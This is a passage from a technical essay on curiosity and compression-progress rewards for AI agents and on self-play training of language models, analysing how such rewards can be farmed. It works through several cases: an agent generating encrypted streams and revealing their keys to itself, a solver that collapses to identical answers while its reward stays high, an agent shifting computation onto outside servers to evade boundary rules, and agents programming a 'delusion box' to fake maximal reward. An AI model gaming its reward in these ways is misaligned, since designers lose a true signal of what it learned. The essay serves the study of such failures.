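Problems can also become too alike. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of a proposer's problems stops growing early in training, at about the same time as the solver's gains level off. Standard measures of varied wording miss this, so the problems can look different while testing much the same thing. A method that kept the problems varied improved a solver with 8 billion parameters by 4.4 points on average, which makes repetition a likely cause of the stall. Models may drift into repetition even when they aren't rewarded for writing problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between copies of a language model tend to settle into similar states whatever the topic.

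The most dramatic failures occur when the solver's own reward goes wrong. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of programs it had written. In some runs, the solver earned reward for matching the program's true output. In others, it answered each problem 16 times, and each answer earned reward in proportion to how many of the 16 agreed with it. The researchers also varied whether they filtered the training data to include only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a toy language whose programs always return a single definite integer.

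The table gives the share of correct predictions after training. Before training, the model was right about 14 per cent of the time in Python and 53 per cent in the toy language. The ranges cover runs that used different rewards for the proposer.

| Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Toy language, filter on | Toy language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
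| Agreeing with its other answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

With agreement as the reward and no filter, the Python solver learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum while almost none of its answers were correct. Its scores on separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code also collapsed. High reward and failure on outside tests do appear together here, but it was the solver that received the reward. The solver also hadn't found any real pattern in the programs, whereas an agent with an encryption box does compress its history.

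The unfiltered Python runs failed even when answers were checked against the truth. The proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python listed the items of a set. In the toy language, where this can't happen, a solver whose answers were checked this way stayed near its starting level. Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement instead, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think the proposer then wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

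Small failures in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5 per cent of the invalid programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score only fell from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. When the filter let through 40 per cent, the solver scored 0.4 per cent on predicting outputs, while its average over several tests was still slightly above its starting level. A broad average can therefore hide a collapse in the skill that the model is practising.

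Even with a perfect filter, learning eventually stopped. In the version with true answers, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by practising on stored problems, and levelled off after about 440. Late in a filtered run that rewarded agreement, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems entered the training data.

### Problems drawn from documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a real document, writes a question and takes the correct answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Training ran for 640 rounds and used 20,000 documents, some intended for mathematics and others for general reasoning.

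The proposer's reward depends on v = s(1 − s), which is greatest when the solver succeeds half the time:

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

A question earns a reward of 1 if the solver answers it correctly in four of eight attempts, and about 0.37 if it succeeds only once. Absolute Zero would give 0.875 for a single success. SPICE scored 44.9 per cent overall when trained with its own formula and 40.7 per cent with Absolute Zero's. But the best formula evidently depends on the rest of the system, since accuracy fell by 2 per cent when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero itself a reward that peaked at a success rate of one half.

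Liu and colleagues tested the value of the documents by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with and without them. Its average score on eleven outside tests rose from 35.8 per cent to 40.7 without documents and to 43.9 with them, a difference of 3.2 points. Training without documents therefore achieved about 60 per cent of the gain made with them, which is further evidence that learning from self-made problems can transfer to other tasks.

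The comparison doesn't show why the documents helped. They give the proposer fresh subjects, which could prevent repetition, but they also supply correct answers and facts that the solver isn't shown. Correct answers alone may matter a lot. Liu and colleagues cite R-Zero, a system that writes its own questions without documents and also has to decide which answers are right. It improved at first but got worse after three or four rounds, while the accuracy of its answer labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

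A proposer that works from documents can still invent arbitrary details. SPICE's proposer first used a passage on the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter. Later in training, it used the same passage to generate a question about an alien civilisation whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to find the distance to the star. The aliens don't affect the answer, but the solver has to use the real relation between size, distance and apparent width, which also applies to other objects. A complicated or invented setting is therefore not enough to show that a proposer is farming reward.

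### Stalling with and without reward

Gains can stop for two reasons. The proposer may run out of useful problems, in which case its reward should also fall. Curiosity should work this way when nothing is left to learn, and Bailey and colleagues' unchanging proposer seems to have reached that point. Or the proposer may keep earning reward while the solver learns nothing that helps on other problems, which is farming. To tell which has happened, researchers need to track both the proposer's reward and scores on problems the model never practises.

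No published study appears to show a proposer's reward staying high while such outside scores stall. Zhao and colleagues recorded both, but their outside scores were rising. Their settings imply roughly a million model outputs per run, well short of the four million after which Bailey and colleagues saw their proposer drift. The two systems also differ in many other ways. Bailey and colleagues trained for long enough to see the drift, but their targets were also training problems. Pu and colleagues' stalled run is ambiguous because their proposer's reward was 1 − s, which gives the full reward even for a problem that the solver never solves. Their proposer could have received high rewards for problems that were useless for training.

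## Charging for computation and time

Schmidhuber's basic measure counts bits and ignores time, so extra computation doesn't reduce his agent's reward. A designer could try to discourage farming by penalizing computation, for example by adding a term for running time to the compressor's score or by subtracting from the agent's reward for every step it computes. The designer could also rely on the agent's limited lifetime, since an hour spent on ciphers can't be spent on anything else.

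### Running time in the compressor's score

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber offers a second way to measure a compressor p on a history h:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h).

Here l(p) is again the program's length in bits, and τ is the number of steps the program takes to reproduce the history. Halving the running time improves the score as much as shortening the program by one bit. A program that runs a million times slower than another still scores better if it is more than 20 bits shorter.

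The measure comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Suppose someone wants a program that reproduces a certain string and has no idea which one to try. Trying programs one after another fails as soon as one of them runs forever. Levin's method tries many programs in each round and gives the shorter ones more time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the procedure, which for programs written in bits works as follows:

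1. Set a total time limit T of one step.
2. Give every program of l bits up to 2⁻ˡ × T steps, which must also cover the time needed to test its result.
3. If no program succeeds, double T and start again.

A ten-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets enough time once T exceeds 2¹⁰ × 1,000 = 1,024,000, which happens when T reaches 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In general, the method finds a program p when T is about 2^l(p) × τ, whose logarithm is l(p) + log₂ τ. Schmidhuber's measure is therefore the logarithm of the time Levin's search would need to find the program. The lowest value of this measure among programs that output a given string is the string's Levin complexity, Kt. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes the search as impractical in this form because its running time has huge constant factors.

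The speed prior assigns probabilities using a similar trade-off between program length and running time. Schmidhuber introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), along with a way to sample from it. A computer flips a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i flips, sets a limit of 2ⁱ steps. It then runs a program whose bits also come from coin flips, halving the remaining time whenever the program needs another bit. Doubling a program's running time thus makes it about half as likely. Adding one bit to its length makes it about a quarter as likely, because the coin has to produce the right bit and the program loses half its remaining time. A string with Levin complexity Kt has a probability of at most 2^(−Kt), so strings with high Kt complexity have low probability, as *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) also notes.

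Counting running time adds very little to a real compressor's score. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a program that compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes. It predicts the text with a neural network of 163 million parameters, which keeps learning as it works through the file. The decompressor repeats this learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain the finished network. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that two Nvidia B200 graphics processors need about a week to compress the file and about a week to restore it. Even if restoring it took 10²² steps, the running time would add only 73 bits, or less than ten bytes, to the score.

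The term for running time also gives the agent a new source of reward. The agent earns one unit whenever it halves the time needed to reproduce the same history. Suppose the history lists the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this rule recursively without storing any results needs about 100 billion steps. One that stores the last two numbers needs about 50. If the two programs are equally long, switching to the faster one earns about 31 units.

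An agent could create such improvements by filling its history with the results of needlessly slow calculations and then speeding them up, but it would earn little reward. The logarithm applies to the time for the whole history, so if everything else already takes 100 billion steps to reproduce, the same improvement halves the total and earns a single unit. Even a program that runs for a year at a trillion steps per second can't earn more than about 65 units by becoming faster. An agent that switched back and forth between a slow and a fast program would gain nothing, since it would lose on each slowdown what it gained on each speed-up. This works only if the designer keeps the negative rewards. Schmidhuber leaves the exact progress formula open, and a version that rewarded improvements but ignored setbacks would let the agent collect the same reward indefinitely.

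### Looks's calculation for a revealed seed

Looks examined how the two measures treat Rayhawk's thought experiment, in which a seed of n random bits produces a stream of 2n bits. Looks concluded that "the criticism disappears" when time is not counted, because the compressor can store the beginning of the stream and a program that searches for the seed.

The stored beginning has to contain about n bits, or half the stream, although Looks describes it as short. There are 2ⁿ possible seeds, and m bits of the stream can distinguish at most 2ᵐ of them. With exactly n bits, about one wrong seed matches by chance. Ten extra bits reduce the expected number of wrong matches to about 0.001. The search program is therefore about as long as a program that contains the seed, so reading the seed earns practically nothing, as Looks says.

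However, this result covers only the reveal. When the compressor first replaces the stored stream with the search program, the description shrinks from 2n bits to about n, and the agent earns the difference. If the compressor is a general method that already includes the search, later streams earn nothing. If it is a stored program that takes in each new stream at full length, the agent earns about n units for every stream, even if nobody reveals a seed.

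With a logarithmic charge for time, Looks scores the search program at about n + log n and the seed program at about n. Reading the seed would then earn only about log n. As a check, the table gives the sum of both parts of the score for three programs that reproduce the stream, leaving out the length of the generator's code and other constants.

| Program | Length | log₂ of running time | Total |
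|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the stored stream | 2n | log₂ n | 2n + log₂ n |
| Stores n bits of the stream and searches for the seed | n | n + log₂ n | 2n + log₂ n |
| Stores the seed and runs the generator | n | log₂ n | n + log₂ n |

Testing 2ⁿ seeds against n bits each takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which has a base-2 logarithm of n + log₂ n. Looks's figure for the search program therefore includes its running time but omits the n bits of the stream it must contain. With those bits included, the search program scores no better than printing the stream, and reading the seed earns about n units instead of log n. Looks's result would hold if the program could read the stream while running without those bits being counted, but then the agent would have to keep the stream and would save no space.

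Guessing part of the seed doesn't shorten the search once the chance of a wrong guess is counted. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a machine that looks for an n-bit secret by guessing the first k bits and trying every possibility for the rest. The search takes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the time divided by the probability of success is 2ⁿ whatever k is. Similarly, if a box reveals k bits of the seed, a compressor must store them but needs k fewer bits of the stream to identify the rest, so the length stays the same while the search becomes 2ᵏ times shorter. Under the logarithmic charge, each revealed bit of the seed therefore earns one unit.

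For the megabyte stream with a 128-bit seed and 2,000 bits of code, the search program would total about 2,275 units, including 140 bits of the stream and 135 units for running time. The seed program would total 2,151. An agent that could use any program would therefore earn only about 124 units from the reveal. But the search would have to test up to 2¹²⁸ seeds, which no computer could finish. This physical limit rules out the search program. The logarithmic charge for running time contributes almost nothing to ruling it out, because 135 units is only about the charge for storing 17 letters of text.

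Looks concedes that compression progress is meant for agents "too resource-constrained to brute-force random seeds". Such an agent still earns 7,997,872 units from the reveal, minus a charge if the generator is slower than printing the stored stream. That charge is less than seven units even if the generator takes 100 times as long.

### A price for every step

A designer who wants computation to cost more can subtract a fixed price for each step from the agent's reward:

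net reward = bits saved − λ × steps computed,

where λ is the price in bits per step. This charge grows much faster than a logarithm. The logarithmic term charges 26 units for 67 million steps, while a price of 0.015 bit per step charges about a million.

Achille and Soatto give a general reason for this kind of penalty, using tasks in which a program can check any proposed answer, such as finding a mathematical proof. Penalizing time makes a solver use what it has learned, because otherwise it could try every possible answer without learning anything. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data share with the solution.

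Applied to a seed that the agent must find by trial, the price works as they suggest. Suppose that a 20-bit seed produces a stream of 1,000,000 bits, and the agent compares 64 bits of the stream with the output of each candidate. Testing all 2²⁰ seeds takes about 67 million steps. The agent saves just under a million bits, so the full search stops paying at a price of roughly 0.015 bit per step. (If the agent stops at the right seed, it needs only half as many steps on average, which doubles the break-even price.)

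If someone reveals the seed, the agent only has to run the generator once more, which takes about a million steps if each bit takes one step. A charge of 0.015 bit per step deducts 15,000 bits from the reward and leaves more than 980,000. By Achille and Soatto's measure, the 20 revealed bits are the kind of information that makes a solver faster. The charge therefore makes revealing a seed more attractive than searching for one. To remove the net reward from a revealed seed, the designer would have to charge nearly one bit per step, or about half a bit if the charge also covered producing the stream.

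The agent can also make the search worthwhile again by producing a longer stream. Finding the same 20-bit seed takes no longer when the stream is a billion bits long, because each test still uses only 64 bits. The search then takes about 67 million steps and reproducing the stream takes a billion, so the agent saves about 0.94 bit per step.

Genuine discoveries often save far fewer bits per step than the search for the 20-bit seed. Learning that slightly more boys than girls are born saves about 2,300 bits on a record of eight million births. If the agent takes one step to process each birth, a charge of about 0.0003 bit per step cancels that saving. The charge that stops the seed search would total 120,000 bits over the same record.

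The difference is much larger for text. The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. In September 2024, the winning entry cut the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128, a saving of 14.3 million bits. The program runs for nearly 50 hours, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ steps if each cycle of a 2.7-gigahertz processor counts as one. At 0.015 bit per step, the charge for a single run would be about 500,000 times the reward for the improvement. To make the run worthwhile, the designer would have to lower the charge to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bit per step. The total charge for the million steps after a revealed seed would then be 0.03 bits.

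An agent doing science is also charged for its failures. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that measuring how much progress a single piece of data offers may require a full training run. If most runs lead nowhere, the reward from the successful ones has to offset the charges for all of them. An agent with an encryption box avoids failed runs because it knows in advance that the next key will work. Schmidhuber's procedure adds a charge because it tests each new compressor on the whole history. If the history is a billion bits long and each bit takes one step, a charge of 0.015 bit per step comes to 15 million bits for a single test, so any smaller discovery would leave the agent with a net loss.

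Achille and Soatto argue that the right balance between time and success depends on the task, the environment and the user, so a designer can't fix it during training. Adjusting the penalty on computation and time for each task would help with slow but valuable research. But the designer would have to know which tasks were valuable, and an agent with a curiosity reward is supposed to find that out for itself. The agent may also avoid part of the penalty by having other machines do the work. For example, the box's encryption adds nothing to the penalty if only the agent's own steps count.

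### Time limits

A designer could limit running time and apply no penalty below the limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses such a limit to define what an observer can learn, and the Hutter Prize, which pays about one euro for every 230 bytes saved, applies one in practice. The prize's time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one of the test laptops. Programs may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor.

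The contest is a close real-world counterpart to a reward for compression progress, but the limit can exclude better compressors. He's program beats the September 2024 record by about 5.4 million bytes, which would earn roughly €24,000 under the prize's formula, but it isn't eligible because it breaks the rules on time and graphics processors.

A limit like this has almost no effect on an encryption box, because an agent that knows the key needs only milliseconds to reproduce a megabyte. It does stop the agent from searching for long keys. In 49 hours, a computer that tests a billion keys per second can try every combination of about 47 unknown bits. But an agent that chooses its own puzzles can use a shorter key.

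### The opportunity cost of a finite life

Schmidhuber needs no extra term to account for time, because his agent maximises the total reward it expects before the end of its life. It should therefore choose whatever yields the most reward for the time it takes. He writes that the agent will lose interest in data that take more effort to make compressible than other data do. This would steer it away from noise and very difficult problems, but towards an encryption box if the box yielded more reward per hour than the world did.

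Whether the agent earns more reward from the world or from ciphers depends partly on how much it already knows. A beginner can learn a great deal from the world quickly. Ordinary zip software shrinks the Hutter Prize's gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 300 megabytes. A compressor that discovered how to do the same would save about 5.6 billion bits, as much as 700 revealed keys to megabyte streams would save. After that, progress becomes slow. The prize's two winning entries of 2024 came seven months apart, and the second saved 14.3 million bits more than the first, which is less than two revealed keys would save. A beginner might therefore study the world first, as a scientist does, and turn to ciphers only after learning the easy regularities.

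Many real-world observations and experiments also take the same amount of time however fast the agent's computer is. An agent that observes one birth per minute needs about 15 years to record eight million births. But a faster processor produces and decodes encrypted streams more quickly, so the reward per hour from computed data rises as computers improve.

Having to build the box first is a weaker obstacle than it may seem. Suppose that an agent receives 100,000 bits per second through its sensors and that learning about the world earns it 1,000 units per second. A finished box would earn it nearly 100,000 units per second through the same sensors, provided that every new key paid. If w is the rate from the world, m the rate from the box, B the time needed to build it and T the agent's remaining life, building it pays when

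m × (T − B) > w × T.

With these numbers, T has to be only about one per cent longer than B, so the agent would spend ten years building the box if it expected to live more than about five weeks afterwards.

Schmidhuber's formula gives a reward in ten years the same weight as one today, but a designer could make the agent discount later rewards. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.1 per cent, a reward ten years away keeps about 2.6 per cent of its value. A long-lived agent would still build the box, because the box yields 100 times as much reward as the world. At 0.2 per cent per day, the agent wouldn't build it, but would also refuse a ten-year scientific project unless the project eventually yielded about 1,500 times as much reward as the agent's other options.

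Looks argues that people discount the future differently, valuing a reward r after a delay t at about r/(1 + t). This curve falls steeply at first, so people often choose a small immediate reward over a larger total, even when they had planned otherwise. An agent with such preferences might keep putting off building a box. If it came across a finished one, the quick rewards would make the box especially attractive.

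A limited lifetime does help when farming earns less reward over time. If the compressor is a general method that already knows how to use revealed keys, further keys earn nothing, so the agent has reason to stop farming. Writing the opposite of the compressor's predictions also becomes less rewarding, because each stream takes longer to make and decode than the last. Suppose the first megabyte takes one second, and each later one takes a second longer than the one before. After 8,000 rounds, a stream takes more than two hours and earns 1,000 units per second, the same as the world in the example above. The agent would therefore return to the world after farming for about a year. On a computer ten times as fast, it would farm for about ten years.

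## Requiring the data to come from the environment

A penalty on computation barely reduces the reward from revealing a key, because decrypting a stream takes so few steps. A designer could instead restrict which data can earn reward. Under the simplest such rule, the agent earns reward only for compressing data that arrives through its senses, not data it has computed itself.

### Paying only for observations

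Schmidhuber almost adopts this rule when he defines the history as "actions and sensory observations". If an agent runs a generator in its working memory and keeps the output there, the output never enters the history, so the agent gets no reward for compressing it. (His 1997 betting system is an exception, because it treats internal storage as part of the environment.) But the history includes the agent's actions, so the agent can still add the output by typing it out.

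To close this gap, the designer can take the actions as given and measure only the observations:

reward = C(p_old, o | a) − C(p_new, o | a).

Here o stands for the observations, a for the actions, and C(p, o | a) for the length of a program p that reproduces o when it receives a as input. If the agent types a megabyte of text and watches it appear on a screen, the program needs only the rule that screens show what someone types. The agent earns a small reward for learning this rule and none for the text itself.

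The program also has to read the actions in order. Otherwise, the agent could watch eight million bits of white noise and then type them all out. A new program could copy the noise from those later actions, which add no bits to its length, and the agent would earn nearly eight million units of reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) imposes the necessary condition on its models of environments, in which an observation may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

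Even under this stricter rule, an agent can still earn reward with Yudkowsky's encryption box. The box is outside the agent and draws its own random key, so its stream counts as ordinary observations and revealing the key earns as much as before. An agent with a laptop doesn't need to build anything, because one short command can make the laptop draw a seed from its hardware, display the stream and show the seed a minute later.

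Under this rule, some useful thinking earns no reward. The agent may still think about old observations for as long as it likes, but a mathematical proof earns reward only if it helps compress something the agent has observed. The thought experiments that Herrmann and colleagues ran without any outside input would earn nothing.

### Notebooks, tools and the edge of the agent

The rule also requires a boundary between the agent and the world. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) shows how much the placement of this boundary matters for language models. A model often runs inside a controller, a program that writes the model's prompts, checks its answers and decides whether it should try again. A prompt from the controller is outside input if the boundary surrounds only the model, but it is computed by the system itself if the boundary surrounds the whole workflow. Notes, files and software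 libraries can also be inside or outside the boundary.

Suppose a language model runs a script that saves a pseudorandom megabyte in one file and its seed in another. If the boundary between the model and its environment is drawn around the model's weights, both files are observations, and reading them in turn can earn nearly eight million units of reward. Extending the boundary to include the model's computer makes the data internal, so it earns nothing, but the model could then run the script on a rented server, which is outside the boundary.

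If the designer counted everything the agent builds or controls as part of the agent, the agent would earn no reward for what its own scientific instruments record, such as data from telescopes and particle detectors. Sunehag's solution is to choose one boundary and keep it fixed throughout a comparison. This is enough for comparing two systems, but an agent rewarded only for data from the environment has a reason to move its computation across whatever boundary the designer chose.

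Laurent Orseau, who studies theoretical models of intelligent agents, doubts that the boundary between agent and environment is real. In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he points out that the usual framework places the agent's mind outside its environment, although any real program runs on a computer inside the world. He also asks how anyone can identify an agent "as a single systemic entity" if it can copy itself or spread across many machines.

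A telescope and an encryption box are both devices that the agent builds and then watches, but only the telescope's data help to show how the rest of the world works. A designer could therefore reward the agent for what the data reveal about the laws of its environment, regardless of where the data came from.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and considers every environment a program could produce. AIXI maximises an external reward, which Orseau's agent does not need.

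The agent starts with a list of programs, each a possible environment, and gives each program q a prior weight ρ(q), such as 2^(−|q|). A program stays on the list as long as it outputs exactly what the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. Let ρ(h) be the total weight of the programs that are consistent with the history h. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the agent's utility as

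u(h) = −ρ(h),

which the agent tries to maximise a fixed number of steps ahead. The more possible environments it rules out, the higher its utility.

For example, the list may have four programs with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If all four predict an empty room behind a door, opening the door rules out none of them and utility stays at −1. If the first program predicts that a button turns on a red light and the others predict a green one, pressing the button leaves programs with a total weight of 1/2, whichever light turns on. Utility rises to −1/2, so the agent presses the button.

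Leike and Hutter describe a later version that maximises the entropy of its future observations,

Σ −ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e),

where ξ(e) is the probability the agent gives to a possible sequence of future observations e. This works when the environment contains no chance, because a surprising observation then always rules something out. With noise it fails, since every fair coin flip brings one bit of entropy forever. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent had the same noisy-TV problem.

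Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by letting the possible environments include chance. "This coin is fair" can then be one of the laws the agent considers. The agent maximises its information gain, which measures how far an observation moves its beliefs about the laws. If w(ν) is the probability of environment ν before the observation and w′(ν) the probability afterwards, the information gain is

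Σ w′(ν) log₂ (w′(ν) / w(ν)).

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the agent sees tails, it becomes certain that the coin is fair and gains one bit. If it sees heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent gains about 0.08 bits. Once the agent has seen tails, further flips can't change its beliefs, so it earns nothing more. The entropy-seeking agent would keep earning one bit per flip.

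Herrmann and colleagues used the same formula in their 2022 system, but applied it to beliefs about a single yes-or-no answer. Schmidhuber also lists a 1995 system of his own that based its reward on the difference between prior and posterior.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that the expected information gain from a course of action equals the average gap between each environment's predictions and the agent's overall prediction. The agent therefore expects to learn from an action only if the environments it still considers possible predict different results. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent even learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

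### Running a known program

Orseau argues that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there. For an ideal reasoner, this follows from the formula. If the agent knows a program and its input, every environment that fits its history gives the same output with certainty. Seeing the output doesn't change any of the probabilities, so each logarithm in the formula is log₂ 1 = 0.

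The argument relies on a strong property of ideal reasoning, that a Bayesian "knows the consequences of all of its beliefs" (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Similarly, a coherent reasoner must assign probability one to the output of any program that halts (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Inductive Coherence*, 2016). Such a reasoner would learn nothing from computing a million digits of π or from running a cellular automaton whose rule and starting row it knows.

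The agent also could not earn reward by writing the opposite of its own predictions, a trick that works against any compressor that predicts one bit at a time. Leike and Hutter use the same trick to prove that no program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor on which AIXI relies. If a program could compute them, another program could output the opposite of each one, and the predictor would give the first t bits of the resulting sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the predictor's probability for a computable sequence never falls below a fixed positive minimum, and 2⁻ᵗ does for large t, which is a contradiction.

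### How the prior limits the total

An ideal agent can also run out of things to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which has the same average value as the formula above. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the agent can't expect to gain more in total than the entropy of its prior. With 1,024 equally likely environments, for instance, it can expect to gain at most ten bits.

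This limit helps only if the prior's entropy is finite. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by giving each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1 + ε)), where K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity and ε is a small positive number. Their agent, Inq, combines outside rewards with exploration and explores more often when it expects to learn more. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring eventually falls to zero.

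If the designer rewards the expected gain separately at every step, the rewards can add up to more than this, because the agent may be mistaken about what it will learn. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, limit the damage. For N equally likely environments, they prove that the average total is at most

6 ln² N + 14 ln N + 8,

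measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. They also show that in some cases the total really does grow with the square of ln N.

### The encryption box under information gain

Suppose the agent knows how an encryption box works and lacks only the 128-bit key. We can treat the key as part of the environment's law, which gives 2¹²⁸ equally likely environments. An ideal reasoner can work out the key from the start of the stream, for an information gain of log₂ 2¹²⁸ = 128 bits. The rest of the stream and the reveal earn nothing. The reward for compression progress was more than 62,000 times as large. Even the bound for step-by-step rewards is only about 70,000 bits, less than one per cent of the stream's length.

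The agent can also treat the key as random. It then considers only one environment, in which the box draws its key by chance. No key is evidence against such a draw, so the information gain is zero for every key, including the first.

An agent that considers all computable environments includes both programs with the key written into them and programs that leave the key to chance. A program of the first kind is about 128 bits longer. Under a prior of 2^(−K), each such program has 2¹²⁸ times less weight, but there are 2¹²⁸ of them, so the two possibilities start with about equal weight, and the gain from the key is about 64 bits. Under Cohen and colleagues' prior with ε = 0.1, the programs with built-in keys together have only about 1/7,000 of the weight of the chance version, and the gain is about 0.02 bits.

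The table compares the rewards for several kinds of data. The first column of figures is for a compressor with limited computing time, and the other two are for an ideal reasoner.

| Data | Compression progress | Entropy-seeking | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key with its eight-million-bit stream | 7,997,872 | 128 | 0 to 128 |
| Second key with its stream | 0 or 7,999,872 | 128 | 0 to 128 |
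| 8,000,000 flips of a coin known to be fair | 0 | 8,000,000 | 0 |
| Sex of 8,000,000 babies | about 2,300 | about 7,997,700 | about 10 |

The last row shows a weakness of information gain. If the agent starts with every birth ratio equally likely, eight million births narrow its estimate enough to earn it about ten bits. It could earn more than twelve times as much by learning a random key, although the key is useless outside its own stream. The agent could also give the box a longer key, and earn up to a million bits from a million-bit key. Information gain therefore removes the enormous reward for a long stream, but the agent can still earn more from learning a random key than from learning a useful law.

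Treating all such details as chance would solve this, but an agent that did so would earn nothing for exploring the map, because the course of a river also depends on accidents. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis accompanying a software demonstration of these agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". That choice determines the entire reward for the encryption box.

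### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau tested several kinds of ideal agent in a thought experiment about self-deception. Between the agent and the rest of the world is a delusion box, a device that can change each observation before the agent receives it. At every step, the agent sends the box a program and separately chooses an action in the world outside. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. The agents respond as follows:

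- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If r is the average reward it would otherwise receive, it starts doing so at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, this is two thirds.
- A goal-seeking agent programs the box to show it that it has reached its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for each correct prediction, programs the box to output an easily predictable sequence. It blinds itself to the world, much like an agent in a dark room.
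- A knowledge-seeking agent may use the box at times but will not rely on it constantly.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the false observations because it wrote the program that produces them. These observations can't help it distinguish between environments that contain the same box but differ outside it. To rule out any of those environments, the agent has to let real observations through.

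Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an optimal version that already knows how the environment will respond. It also doesn't cover an encryption box with a random key, because the agent doesn't choose that key. The 2011 agent assumes that nothing in its environment is random, so it would treat each new key as knowledge. An agent rewarded for compression progress would earn reward even from the delusion box, since it could send the box a program that reverses its compressor's predictions.

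*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that another way to avoid self-deception is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of its raw observations. This requires an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. An accurate model wouldn't exclude the encryption box either, because the box and its stream really exist.

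### Agents that can't think everything through

These results depend on unlimited computation. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the choices of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent only by making a series of guesses that eventually stop changing, with no general way to tell when they have stopped. For exactly optimal agents, they prove only a weaker form of computability.

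A real agent can know a program without knowing what the program will output. *Logical Induction* (2016) distinguishes this uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Someone may know a computer's algorithm but not its input, which might depend on an unseen coin toss. Or they may know everything about the computer but not have worked out its output, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin toss but not about the unfinished calculation.

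An agent that treats the unfinished calculation like a coin toss will change its beliefs when the answer appears. If it gives equal odds to 0 and 1 for each binary digit of π, it will seem to gain a million bits of information from a million digits, while an ideal reasoner would gain none. The designer could try to exclude such gains by counting only changes in beliefs about laws, but a neural network doesn't store laws separately from their consequences. For example, cellular automaton rule 54 can be written in eight bits, but a network's parameters can keep changing for a long time as it learns shortcuts for predicting the rule's output.

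A secure generator's stream looks random to a limited agent, which can learn almost no structure from it. If the agent were rewarded only for lasting improvements in its model, it would gain almost nothing from watching the stream, but if it were rewarded for surprise, it could keep earning reward from the stream forever.

The order of the data also matters, as with the chess records. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes another experiment, in which models trained on pairs of rows eight steps apart in the cellular automaton rule 30. Models that saw the earlier row first reached the lowest possible average prediction error, but models that saw the later row first did not, even though both orders contain the same total information for an ideal reasoner.

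### Later work

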